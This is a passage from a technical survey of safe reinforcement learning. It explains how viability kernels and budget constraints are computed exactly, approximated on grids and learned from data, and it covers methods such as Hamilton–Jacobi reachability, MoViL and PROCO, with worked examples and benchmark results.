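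Chang also considers an extra allowance that varies between states, equal to 1 − γ times the difference between the reference policy's future cost and the current policy's. This version does not guarantee that the new policy stays within the limit. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the reference policy moves from x at no cost to z, where it incurs a cost of 1 per step, so its future cost at x is 1. The current policy instead moves from x to y, also at no cost, and incurs 1 per step there. At y the reference policy would incur 2 per step, for a future cost of 4 against the current policy's 2, so the extra allowance at y is 1. A new policy that incurs 2 per step at y passes the test in every state, but its future cost at x is 2, twice the limit. The allowance at y depends only on future costs from y, although the current policy has already used up the limit at x. Using the smallest allowance across all states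 in every state would avoid the error.

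## Computing the kernel when the model is known

The one-step checks compare each action with the viability kernel or the least future cost, which must be computed first. When the model is known, a simple way to compute the kernel is to start with the safe set and repeatedly delete the states from which no action leads back into the remaining set.

### Deleting doomed states

1. Let K₀ be the safe set G.
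2. Let Kₙ₊₁ contain the states of Kₙ in which some action leads back into Kₙ. If transitions are random, every possible next state must lie in Kₙ.
3. Stop when a round deletes nothing.

Kₙ is the finite-horizon kernel for n steps, because a state allows n + 1 safe steps exactly when one safe step can lead from it to a state that allows n more.

For the braking car, each round adds one more move of full braking to the required distance. From speed 4, these moves cover 3, 2, 1 and 0 cells, so the required distance starts at 0 and is 3, 5, 6 and 6 after the first four rounds. The state (5, 4), with 5 free cells, therefore passes the two-step test and fails the three-step test.

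No round deletes a state of the kernel. If a round deletes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads back into the set, so the set is controlled invariant and must be the kernel. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues found the kernel of their fishery this way. The first round deleted some states and the second deleted none.

With N safe states, at most N rounds can delete any states before the procedure stops. With infinitely many states, it may never stop. For example, if the car has no top speed, the requirement at speed v takes v − 1 rounds to reach its final value, so after any number of rounds some doomed states remain at higher speeds. But each doomed state is deleted after finitely many rounds, so in this case the sets converge to the kernel.

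### When the sets converge

Let K∞ be the set of states that survive every round. It always contains the kernel. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the procedure to learn kernels from recorded data, and they prove that K∞ equals the kernel under three conditions:

- The safe set is closed.
- The set of actions is non-empty and compact, which for actions described by finitely many numbers means closed and bounded.
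- Transitions are continuous: a small change in the state or action changes the next state, or its probability distribution, only slightly.

To see why, take a state s in K∞, and let Aₙ be the set of actions that lead from s into Kₙ. None of these sets is empty, because no round removes s. Each contains the next, because the sets Kₙ shrink. Continuity and compactness make them all closed and bounded. A nested sequence of non-empty compact sets has a point in common, so some action belongs to every Aₙ. This action leads into every Kₙ, and therefore into K∞. So K∞ is controlled invariant and lies inside the kernel. If transitions are random, the action leads into each Kₙ with probability one, and therefore into their intersection with probability one.

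Without compactness the theorem can fail. Suppose that in state s the agent picks any whole number n, survives exactly n steps and then enters a forbidden state. The agent can survive any finite number of steps by picking a large enough n, but it can't survive forever. Here Aₙ consists of the numbers greater than n, and no number belongs to all of these sets. K∞ contains only s, and no action leads from s back to s, so the procedure would need another round after infinitely many to remove it.

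A bounded set of actions can cause the same problem if it is not closed. Suppose the agent picks a position greater than 0 and at most 1, the position doubles at every step, and positions above 1 are forbidden. Smaller positions take longer to exceed 1, but all of them eventually do. Adding the choice 0 closes the set and makes the starting state viable, because a position of 0 stays at 0 when doubled.

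Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, state a version of the theorem that assumes a compact safe set. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, assume only that the safe set is closed. This is too weak, because the example with whole numbers meets their conditions but the theorem's conclusion fails for it. The error does not affect their race cars, because the track is bounded and the cars have finitely many actions.

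### Outer and inner approximations

Stopping the deletions early leaves an outer approximation of the kernel, and an agent that relies on it can enter a doomed state. Suppose the deletions stop after two rounds and the one-step check uses K₂. At (9, 4), the check allows the car to keep its speed because the next state, (5, 4), is in K₂. At (5, 4), no action passes the check, and the car can no longer avoid the wall. The error grows with speed. At speed 10, K₂ requires only 17 free cells, but the car needs 45 to stop.

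An inner approximation contains only states in the kernel, though it may miss some. If it is also controlled invariant, an agent that starts inside it can stay safe forever without leaving it. One way to build such a set is to start with a small one and add states. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, use the fact that a state belongs to the kernel if the system can get from it to a controlled invariant set without leaving the safe set. For the car, one can start with the states in which it stands still and, in each round, add the safe states from which some action leads into the current set. The set is controlled invariant after every round, so the computation can stop after any of them.

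| Rounds | Free cells required at speed 4, deleting states | Free cells required at speed 4, adding states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No state accepted |
| 1 | 3 | No state accepted |
| 2 | 5 | No state accepted |
| 3 | 6 | No state accepted |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

Adding states to an initial set may never fill the whole kernel, because this method misses states from which the agent can stay safe but cannot reach that set. Kittel and colleagues study environmental and economic systems, where the natural initial set contains the states that stay within limits without management. They call states "backwaters" if constant management can keep the system within its limits forever but cannot bring it to that set.

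#### The budget recursion

The least future cost has the same two kinds of approximation. Starting from V₀ = 0, one can repeatedly calculate

Vₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + γVₙ(s′) }.

Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, show that this is the deletion procedure applied to pairs of state and budget. Each round raises the lower boundary of the remaining set. They prove that, with compact control sets, the values never decrease and they converge to the least future cost.

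After n rounds, Vₙ includes only the costs of the next n steps, so it is too low and the set b ≥ Vₙ(s) is an outer approximation of the kernel. In the system that costs 1 at every step, with γ = 1/2, the first three rounds give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while the true value is 2. A budget of 1.5 therefore passes the two-step test although it is too small.

If no step costs more than c_max, the costs ignored after n rounds have a discounted total of at most γⁿc_max/(1 − γ). Adding this amount to Vₙ gives a requirement that is never too low, and the states that meet it form a controlled invariant set. For γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the added amount is 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1 after 459 rounds.

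The undiscounted damage count of Castellano and colleagues has no such bound on later costs. But an agent with a budget of Δ can treat all requirements above Δ alike, so it can cap the count at Δ + 1. With finitely many states, the recursion then stops after finitely many rounds.

### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

A computer cannot check infinitely many states one at a time. In *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994), Patrick Saint-Pierre showed how to approximate the kernel of a system that moves continuously, x′ ∈ Φ(x), with a finite calculation:

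1. Replace the continuous motion with jumps of duration ρ, from x to x + ρv for each available velocity v. The true velocity changes slightly on the way, so enlarge the set of landing points by MLρ²/2 in every direction. Here M is the highest speed and L limits how fast the available velocities change with position.
2. Cover the safe set with a grid, so that every state is within a distance α of a grid point. A jump will usually land between grid points, so enlarge the landing set by α as well. It then always contains at least one grid point.
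3. Delete every grid point whose landing set contains no remaining grid point, and repeat until nothing changes.

The third step always ends if the safe set is bounded, because the grid is then finite. The computed set converges to the true kernel as the time step and the grid spacing shrink, if L is finite and Φ satisfies the conditions of Aubin's theorem. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre extend this convergence result to velocities that change more abruptly with position.

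In the convergence theorem, the grid spacing has to shrink in proportion to the square of the time step ρ. Halving the time step therefore requires a grid four times as fine in each dimension, which in four dimensions has 256 times as many points.

The paper illustrates the method with a point that must stay in a square reaching from −1 to 1 in both directions. The point drifts away from the centre at a speed equal to its distance from it, and the controller can push it in any direction at any speed up to c, where c ≤ 1. The kernel is the disc of radius c around the centre. Inside the disc the controller can cancel the drift, but outside it the drift is faster than the strongest push, so the point eventually leaves the square.

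On any given grid, the enlarged landing sets include states that the real system cannot reach. The computed kernel may therefore contain states from which the real system cannot avoid violating the constraints, although this error vanishes as the grid spacing goes to zero.

The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With 100 points per coordinate, a grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions, 100 million in four and a trillion in six. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014), in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, write that grid methods had historically been limited to systems with fewer than five dimensions.

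*Approximating Backstop Viability Kernels* gives an algorithm for computing a special type of controlled invariant set on a grid with n points per coordinate. Under certain conditions, the error falls in proportion to 1/n if each state takes the label of its nearest grid point, and to 1/n² if a more elaborate method draws the boundary between grid points. In four dimensions, reducing the error tenfold then takes 10,000 times as many points with the first method and 100 times as many with the second.

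For a variable x without an upper limit, such as economic output, Kittel and colleagues replace x with x/(x + m), which lies between 0 and 1. Half the grid then covers values below m, so the user can choose m to put the detail where it is needed.

For linear systems with a convex safe set, Kaynama and colleagues approximate the kernel without a grid. They start from a point known to be viable, pick a random direction and search along it for the farthest point from which they can still find a safe sequence of controls. They repeat this for many directions and take the convex hull of the points found. Every point in the hull is viable, because mixing the starting points and their controls in the same proportions gives another safe run. They applied this to an aircraft model with 12 dimensions. Their kernel only covers a limited time, so an inner approximation of it can still contain states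 from which the system must eventually leave the safe set.

### Racing with an inner approximation

Liniger and Lygeros used both kinds of kernel to race model cars 10 cm long on a track 37 cm wide. Every 0.16 seconds, a planner chooses among up to 129 combinations of speed and turning. It looks three moves ahead and picks the plan that makes the most progress. A car could stay on the track for these three moves and still crash later, so Liniger and Lygeros required every move to end in the kernel.

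The kernel was computed on two grids over position, direction and driving mode. The coarse grid had about 66 million points, spaced 4 cm apart on the track, and the fine one had 157 million.

The standard algorithm covers only the grid points, but a real car is almost always between them. To cover the whole cell around each point, Liniger and Lygeros treat the grid error as a worst-case disturbance. If the car is within a distance r of a grid point, its next position differs from the calculated one by at most Lr, where L now limits the factor by which a difference in the current state can grow in one move. In each round, the modified algorithm keeps a point only if, for every error up to this size, some action leads back into the current set. The action may depend on the error, because the controller can measure where in the cell the car is. The result is an inner approximation of the true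 kernel that approaches it as the grid gets finer.

They first tested the controllers in simulation for 10,000 time steps, or about 23 laps each:

| Kernel | Mean lap time | Steps outside the track limits | Median planning time | Time to compute the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.77 s | 10 | 43.7 ms | – |
| Standard, coarse grid | 8.57 s | 0 | 0.9 ms | 5 hours |
| Standard, fine grid | 8.39 s | 3 | 0.9 ms | 12 hours |
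| Inner, coarse grid | 8.60 s | 1 | 0.9 ms | 44 hours |
| Inner, fine grid | 8.41 s | 6 | 1.0 ms | 110 hours |

The kernel made the cars faster and cut planning time by a factor of more than 40, because the planner could discard bad plans after their first move. Without the kernel, planning sometimes took 334 milliseconds, but a car needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

The inner approximation took about nine times as long to compute as the standard kernel and did not reduce violations. Its guarantee applies to the planner's simplified model, in which the car changes speed instantly, while the simulated car follows more detailed physics. On the real track, the two coarse-grid controllers again performed almost equally. In 200 seconds of driving, the standard kernel led to 42 violations and the inner one to 46, with median lap times of 8.86 and 8.94 seconds. Liniger and Lygeros attribute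 most of these violations to differences between the model and the real car. They describe driving with the inner kernel as safer because the car brakes earlier before curves, but it did not lead to fewer violations.

The inner approximation can also be too conservative to use. On one course with obstacles it was empty, partly because the cars in the model cannot stop. The controller that used the standard kernel completed the same course.

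### The cost of planning with a budget

Adding a budget to the state adds a coordinate for each kind of cost. For a single cost with a limit that must hold on every run, the kernel still takes little computation, because the minimum budget required is one number for each state and action. Maximising reward is harder, since the best action can depend on exactly how much budget is left.

In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) study tasks with H steps in which the accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every step of every run. They do not discount costs, and a cost may be negative, as when a vehicle refuels. If no cost is negative, this constraint is an undiscounted limit on the total cost of every run.

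Finding the best policy is provably NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because the task can represent the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. At step i the agent either takes item i, gaining its value and adding its weight to the total, or skips it. Allowing random choices turned the problem into a linear program under an average limit, but it does not help here, because for every random policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and also respects the limit.

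Finding a policy that respects two budgets is NP-hard, even if any reward is acceptable. Suppose an agent receives a list of numbers and must count each one against either its fuel budget or its noise budget, and each budget is half the total. The agent can stay within both budgets only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

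#### Exact solutions

McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm works forward from the start and lists every pair of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach without exceeding the budget. It then works backward through the list to find the best policy. The forward pass checks only whether the next cost fits the budget, so the list can include pairs from which the agent cannot avoid exceeding the budget later. The backward pass rules these pairs out.

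The running time depends on how many different cost totals can occur. If every cost is a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most 1,001 totals after 100 steps. With arbitrary costs, the number of totals can double at every step. On random knapsack problems with only 15 steps, the algorithm took about a minute.

#### Rounding the accumulated cost

To limit the number of cost totals, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H. Rounding lowers each cost by less than ε/H, so the agent exceeds the budget by at most ε over H steps. The policy collects at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the original budget. For one budget, there are at most about H²c_max/ε totals, which is 10,000 for 100 steps, costs of up to 1 and ε = 1.

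Rounding down gives an outer approximation, since it accepts some pairs that will exceed the true budget. To respect the budget strictly, the agent can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε. The policy is then guaranteed only as much reward as the best policy for the smaller budget, which can be much less than the best reward for B even when ε is tiny. For example, a ship with a budget of 10 can take a route that costs exactly 10, but with a budget of 9.99 it loses the whole reward for that route.

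In McMahan and Zhu's experiments on random knapsack problems, the strict version earned almost as much as the version that may overspend. When 10% overspending was allowed, the rounding algorithm solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. Both results are for the worst of ten random problems of each length. But all of these problems have a single state, so the losses could be larger in other problems.

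#### Average limits and combinations of limits

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies under a cost limit that must hold on average, in every run, or at all times. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy, but it handles only one limit per problem.

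*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this to any fixed number of limits, which may be of different types. For example, a vehicle might have to keep its fuel use within the tank's capacity at all times, its average emissions below one limit and its probability of excessive wear below another. The policy earns at least the best reward available within the limits but may exceed each limit by up to ε. If a limit is on the probability of overspending, the policy may exceed both the budget and the allowed probability by up to ε.

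The method uses successor budgets, as it does for average limits. Even one step of this calculation is as hard as the knapsack problem. If each next state can receive either nothing or a fixed amount, the agent has to choose the most valuable set of states to receive it.

McMahan avoids trying every combination by assigning the budgets one state at a time and recording only the total allocated so far, rounded up to a multiple of a small unit. With 100 budget levels, five possible next states and 1,000 possible values of the rounded total, this takes at most 5 × 100 × 1,000 = 500,000 comparisons for each action, instead of 10 billion. Because rounding up could rule out good choices, the algorithm also relaxes the budget slightly, so the final policy may exceed its limits.

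## Learning the kernel from data

The algorithms described so far need a model that gives the result of every action. An agent without a model has only recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. It can still estimate the kernel by learning a value function, much as it would learn to predict reward. This is easiest when the only constraint is to avoid a set of forbidden states.

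### The worst value along a run

Suppose the designer supplies a function g(s) that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative in safe ones. For the braking car, minus the number of free cells, g = −d, has this property. A run is safe if and only if the largest value of g along it is at most zero. The best that any policy can achieve from s is

Z*(s) = min over policies of { maxₜ g(sₜ) }, with s₀ = s,

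and the kernel is the set of states with Z*(s) ≤ 0.

When actions have predictable results, the worst value of a run occurs either now or later, so

Z*(s) = max { g(s), minₐ Z*(s′) }.

This is a Bellman equation with a maximum in place of the sum. From a state in the kernel, an action is viable if Z*(s′) ≤ 0. For the car, Z* = v(v − 1)/2 − d. At (5, 4), Z* is 1, so even under full braking the car ends up one cell inside the wall.

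Control engineers call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the partial differential equation that replaces the Bellman equation in continuous time. They usually solve that equation on a grid, but a neural network trained on transitions does not need a grid.

The first methods to learn Z* this way looked only for the safest policy. Yu, Ma and colleagues added reward in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm learns the worst value of the current policy and maximises reward while keeping that value at or below zero, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. In a simple test where the agent controls the acceleration of a point, the policy's feasible set closely matched a kernel computed numerically. They also point out that the equation covers a budget that every run must stay within, if g is minus the remaining budget.

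Wang and Zhang describe two successors. RESPO (Milan Ganai and colleagues, 2023) handles random transitions by learning the probability of a future violation. FISOR (Yinan Zheng and colleagues, 2024) learns from recorded data alone. It estimates the lowest worst value among the recorded actions, using an asymmetric error like the one Brahmanage and Kumar use for their budgets.

### How discounting distorts the boundary

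Like the undiscounted recursion for damage, the equation for Z* has many solutions. If g never exceeds 100, then Z = 100 everywhere is a solution that marks every state as doomed. Smaller errors can also persist. A car standing against the wall has Z* = 0, because it can stay there. If the estimate is 0.5 by mistake, the best option is still to stay, and the update returns 0.5. The exact iteration avoids this by starting from Z = g and working upwards, but a neural network both overestimates and underestimates values as it learns.

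In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved the convergence problem with a discount factor:

Z(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max { g(s), minₐ Z(s′) }.

Each update now multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most γ. This makes the update a contraction, so it leaves exactly one estimate unchanged, and repeated updates converge to that estimate from any starting point. Yu and colleagues and FISOR both use this version.

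The new term, (1 − γ) g(s), gives the current state extra weight. In a safe state it is zero or negative, so it can lower the value to zero or below even when a violation lies some way ahead. The discounted value Z never exceeds Z*, so the set of states with Z ≤ 0 contains the whole kernel but may also contain doomed states. With γ = 0.9, the car's doomed state (5, 4) has a value of 0.05, just above zero, so the test rejects it. The state (9, 5) is also one cell short, but its value is −0.86, so the test accepts it. With γ = 0.95, the test correctly rejects (9, 5) but still accepts (14, 6), where the car is again one cell short.

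If g is −1 in every safe state and 1 in every forbidden one, a safe state where the agent can delay a violation by at most t steps has a discounted value of 2γᵗ − 1, which is positive only if γᵗ is greater than one half. With γ = 0.99, the test detects doomed states up to 68 steps before the violation and accepts any that are further away. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) accordingly prove in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that their method rejects all doomed states only if γ is large enough.

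El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the boundary in place by discounting only the future value. In discrete time and for forbidden states, their equation becomes

Z(s) = max { g(s), γ minₐ Z(s′) }.

Its solution, Z, is the smallest achievable maximum of γᵗg(sₜ). Because γᵗ is positive, it doesn't change the sign of g, so Z is positive exactly when a violation is unavoidable. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that this update is also a contraction.

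However, the values now shrink the more steps away a violation is. On an endless safe run, γᵗg(sₜ) approaches zero from below, so Z is exactly zero throughout the kernel. For a doomed state, Z is positive but can be tiny. A car at speed 50 needs 1,225 free cells. If it has 1,224, it hits the wall at the 49th step, and with γ = 0.9 its value is 0.9⁴⁹, about 0.006. A network error of 0.01 could therefore make this state look safe. Values shrink more slowly when γ is closer to 1, but learning also converges more slowly.

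Two other methods avoid discounting. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a limited number of steps, so the values cannot diverge. *Contract2Reach* (2026) divides the undiscounted equation into time steps in a way that produces a contraction, and its solution converges to the original value function.

### Combining reward and safety in one value

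Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, keep Fisac's discounted equation and use its solution to cap the value of reward. Their model includes an adversary that sees each action and then chooses a disturbance. Without the adversary, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min { r(s, a), −g(s) } + γ min { r(s, a) + E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)], Y(s, a) }.

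Y is the discounted safety value of the current policy with its sign reversed, so positive values are safe. Rewards are never negative. If −g and Y are both large, each minimum equals the term with the reward, and the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation. If Y is strongly negative, Q is negative too, however much reward the action would bring. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q can then pursue reward and avoid non-viable actions without a separate safety check. Multiplying g by a large constant K keeps the cap from affecting viable actions.

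Q and Y depend on each other. Y evaluates the policy that Q implies, and a small change in Q can switch the policy abruptly. Rao and colleagues therefore update Y faster than Q. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove two main results:

- Suppose that, in every state of the kernel, Q is non-negative for viable actions and sufficiently negative for the others. The long-run learning dynamics then preserve this property. Estimates that come close to having it approach it exponentially fast.
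- If learning settles near such a Q and K is large enough, the policy converges to the highest reward that any safe policy can earn. K must be at least (2 − γ)r_max / ((1 − γ)δ), where r_max is the largest reward and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the safe policies have in the kernel. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010.

Both results assume that the safety values of non-viable actions are already negative. Discounting can make this false, as it did for the car at (9, 5). A larger K does not help because it leaves the sign unchanged. Rao and colleagues identify the safe set with non-negative safety values only in the limit as γ approaches 1. They show how to combine reward with a correct boundary, but not how to fix one that discounting has moved.

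They also trained neural networks on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. The new method's average cost per run was at most 0.03 on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian's ranged from 0.25 to 153. On 10 tasks, the new method also earned more reward than a policy with a separate safety filter. The proofs do not extend to neural networks. In practice, users also have to tune K by hand because very large values can make training unstable.

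### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang avoid both the shifted boundary and the shrinking values by learning sets instead of a value function. Their method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), applies the deletion procedure to recorded transitions. It starts with the safe set and learns one smaller set per round, or layer:

1. Label each recorded transition 1 if it causes no violation and its next state is in the previous layer's set. Otherwise label it 0.
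2. Train a network to estimate, for each state, the share of recorded actions with label 1.
3. Keep a state if this share is at least a threshold p_min, which is 0.1 in most experiments.
4. Also keep any recorded state whose own run continued safely for as many steps as there have been layers.
5. Stop when further layers hardly change the set.

For the car at (5, 4), all labels are 0 by the third layer, because no action leads to a state from which two more safe steps are possible. At (6, 4) only braking is viable. The state stays in the learned kernel if the recorded drivers braked there 30% of the time. If they braked only 5% of the time, the network's estimate falls below the threshold, and the state stays only as long as the fourth rule keeps it there.

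The fourth rule matters because a later layer can remove a doomed state that an earlier one kept, but cannot restore a viable state that an earlier one deleted. A wrong deletion can also lead to others, because the states that depended on the deleted one lose a way to stay safe.

Training on shares creates another difficulty, because a state is viable if a single good action exists, even if people rarely took it. Wang and Zhang therefore give positive labels a weight of 0.995 and negative ones a weight of 0.005. If 1% of the actions in a state have label 1, the ideal network output is about 0.67. A calibration step then converts the outputs back into shares, so that p_min has the same meaning whatever the weights.

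The labels are always 0 or 1, so the signal is as strong in the hundredth layer as in the first.

#### When the learned set lies inside the kernel

Wang and Zhang prove that the learned set converges to a subset of the kernel under conditions on the data and the network. Transitions must be deterministic, along with the earlier conditions for the exact sets to converge. Let C be a set of safe states in each of which at least a share α of the recorded behaviour leads back into C without a violation. Suppose the network never underestimates a share by more than ε₋ or overestimates one by more than ε₊. If

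ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then after k layers the learned set contains C and lies inside Kₖ, the exact set of states that allow k safe steps.

To prove this for one layer, suppose the previous learned set lies inside Kₖ₋₁. A state outside Kₖ has no action that leads into that learned set, so its true share is zero. The network's estimate is at most ε₊, which is below the threshold, so the method deletes the state. For a state in C, the true share is at least α and the estimate is at least α − ε₋, so the method keeps it. The states that the fourth rule protects belong to Kₖ because their recorded runs show k safe steps.

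For example, if errors never exceed 0.05 in either direction and p_min = 0.1, behaviour in the data must lead back into C at least 15% of the time. The result holds only if the error bounds apply in every relevant state and every layer. The learned set is certain to lie inside the kernel only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

#### The Dubins car

Wang and Zhang tested the learned set on a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. At a speed of 1, its tightest turn has a radius of 1, so it has to start turning well before it reaches the obstacle. The data contained 200,000 transitions with random steering. For comparison, they computed the kernel numerically on a grid of about 330,000 points and classified 60,000 test states, half of them from a ring around the obstacle.

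| Method | Overlap with the reference kernel | Doomed states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% ± 0.25 | 0.42% ± 0.28 | 0.62% ± 0.28 | 46 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 99.07% ± 0.09 | 0.21% ± 0.05 | 0.91% ± 0.09 | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% ± 0.23 | 0.00% | 5.52% ± 0.23 | 84 s |

The overlap is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one. MoViL and the method of El-Hajj and colleagues are about equally accurate, but MoViL trained 65 times faster and did not require a model of the car's dynamics. However, it accepted twice as many states outside the kernel, though results varied widely between runs.

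FISOR's set was too small, even though the exact discounted equation can only make the set too large. A likely reason is that the lopsided error overestimates the danger of the best recorded action, and so makes states look more dangerous than they are.

The test provides little evidence about long horizons. MoViL's overlap passed 99% after eight layers because a car that is going to hit the obstacle does so within a few steps. Discounted values shrink little over so few steps, and El-Hajj and colleagues' method worked without difficulty. MoViL's main theoretical advantage would matter more in a system where failure can become unavoidable hundreds of steps before it happens.

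#### Seventeen benchmark tasks

To turn the learned set into a policy, Wang and Zhang train a second pair of networks to check individual actions. They train the policy to imitate recorded runs with high reward and low cost. If the policy's action fails the check, the agent takes whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost.

They compared this policy with six earlier methods on 17 tasks, eight with simulated robots from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine driving tasks from MetaDrive. The cost limit was 10 per episode, and each result averages three training runs with 20 test episodes each. The table shows four of the methods. Each entry gives the normalised reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit. GSCO, a 2026 method, restricts how far the policy can move from the recorded behaviour.

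| Method | Tasks within the limit | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 17 | 0.56; 0.04 | 0.58; 0.03 |
| GSCO | 17 | 0.52; 0.07 | 0.42; 0.15 |
| FISOR | 16 | 0.43; 0.17 | 0.40; 0.38 |
| LSPC | 9 | 0.50; 0.88 | 0.71; 1.09 |

MoViL earned more reward than GSCO on 14 tasks and less on two. It still incurred a cost of 0.04 times the limit, or 0.4 units per run, whereas an agent that never left the true kernel would incur none. One possible source of this cost is the fallback action, which does not have to pass the test.

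Much of the safety comes from the learned set. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the imitation policy without the test earned slightly more reward than the full method, but its average cost was close to the limit. Always taking the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost led to less reward and a higher cost than the full method. The agent therefore does better when it replaces its preferred action only if that action fails the test.

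### What the data must contain

Wang and Zhang also trained the viability networks on only a quarter of the data, and the results hardly changed on three tasks. The amount of data may therefore matter less than what it contains. According to their theorem, the data must include ways of staying safe in every state that the method is supposed to keep.

The data must also include violations. If they contain none, MoViL labels every transition 1 and never deletes a state. The discounted equation fails in the same way, because when g = −1 in every recorded state, its solution is −1 everywhere and every state looks viable. Xue and colleagues describe how such data arise when an operator stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The record then ends in a doomed state but contains no collision.

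#### How many failures an agent has to see

An agent that learns by acting can produce the missing violations itself, but Yu and colleagues report that their algorithm explores the boundary of the feasible set and causes more violations early in training than cautious methods do.

Massiani and colleagues' theorem on preferred actions implies that the agent only has to learn to reject the non-viable actions it would otherwise choose, which they call the critical set. The agent needs no special exploration to find these actions. If it follows its preferences wherever its current estimate permits, it keeps choosing critical actions until it has learned to exclude them.

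They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one thrust setting. The agent started with a cautious estimate and practised for 20 runs of at most ten steps. It collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in run 15. The final estimate missed 43% of the viable state-action pairs, but these were mostly pairs the agent had no reason to use. Its actions therefore differed from the best safe choice by only 2% of the thrust range on average, and by at most 10%. With a controller that prefers actions at random, every non-viable action is critical, so the estimate had to cover nearly all the viable pairs. After 197 samples it missed only 9% of them.

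The experiment needed only four failures, but a system with many dimensions would probably need more. The experiment also used fixed preferences. Massiani and colleagues note that the critical set changes when the preferred policy does, so an agent still learning to earn reward may have to discover new dangers as it improves.

#### Learning from few recorded violations

When failures are too dangerous to cause or record, Xue and colleagues simulate them. Their method, PROCO, uses recorded data without violations, a written description of the constraint and at most 100 separate examples of unsafe transitions. It adds the missing violations in three stages:

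1. A language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions ask for a stricter rule than the real one. The program must flag all the unsafe examples and an acceptable share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.
2. A set of neural networks learns to predict the next state from the recorded transitions. Starting from recorded states, these networks simulate short runs with some random variation in the actions. PROCO keeps the runs that end in a violation.
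3. The agent learns the discounted worst value from the recorded and simulated data together. For simulated transitions, it uses the worst next state that any of the networks predicts.

Xue and colleagues prove that every doomed state receives a positive value if γ is large enough, provided that a doomed agent always reaches a violation within a fixed number of steps and the true next state is always among the predictions. In practice, prediction errors accumulate over a run and weaken this guarantee. The stricter rule helps because it places unsafe states closer to the doomed ones, so shorter simulations are enough to find them.

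PROCO, an add-on to existing methods, was tested on 17 robot tasks after all violations were removed from the training data. A task counts as safe if the average cost per run is at most 10, and the table shows costs as multiples of that limit.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
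| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |

Imitating the safe records was not enough either, since a policy that only copied them exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks, with an average cost of 4.44 times the limit. PROCO made every method much safer but cut the reward by half or more. Safety got worse when Xue and colleagues left out the simulated runs, the stricter rule or the check against known examples, so even a few recorded violations were useful.

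They then restored the removed violations in stages. With 10%, 20% or 50% restored, FISOR was still much safer with PROCO than without it. With all of them restored, PROCO still lowered the cost but also lowered the reward.

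## Enforcing the condition in training and at run time

An agent that has the kernel, or an estimate of it, can apply the one-step condition directly. It can choose only among viable actions, or it can propose any action and let a filter replace any that fail the check. A designer without a kernel can instead penalise failure so heavily that a reward-seeking agent avoids unviable actions.

### Choosing only among viable actions

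As with a set of forbidden states, restricting the agent to viable actions under an every-run limit leaves an ordinary MDP inside the kernel, once the remaining budget b is part of the state. The permitted actions in (s, b) are those whose minimal required budget m(s, a) is at most b, and the best reward satisfies

U*(s, b) = max { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U*(s′, b′) }, over a with m(s, a) ≤ b,

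where b′ = (b − c(s, a))/γ.

A policy that solves this equation is the best of all policies that respect the limit, including those that use the whole history or choose actions at random. The one-step condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so enforcing it excludes no action that a safe policy could take. Under a limit on average cost, however, a test on single actions can rule out the best policy, as it ruled out the ship's coin toss.

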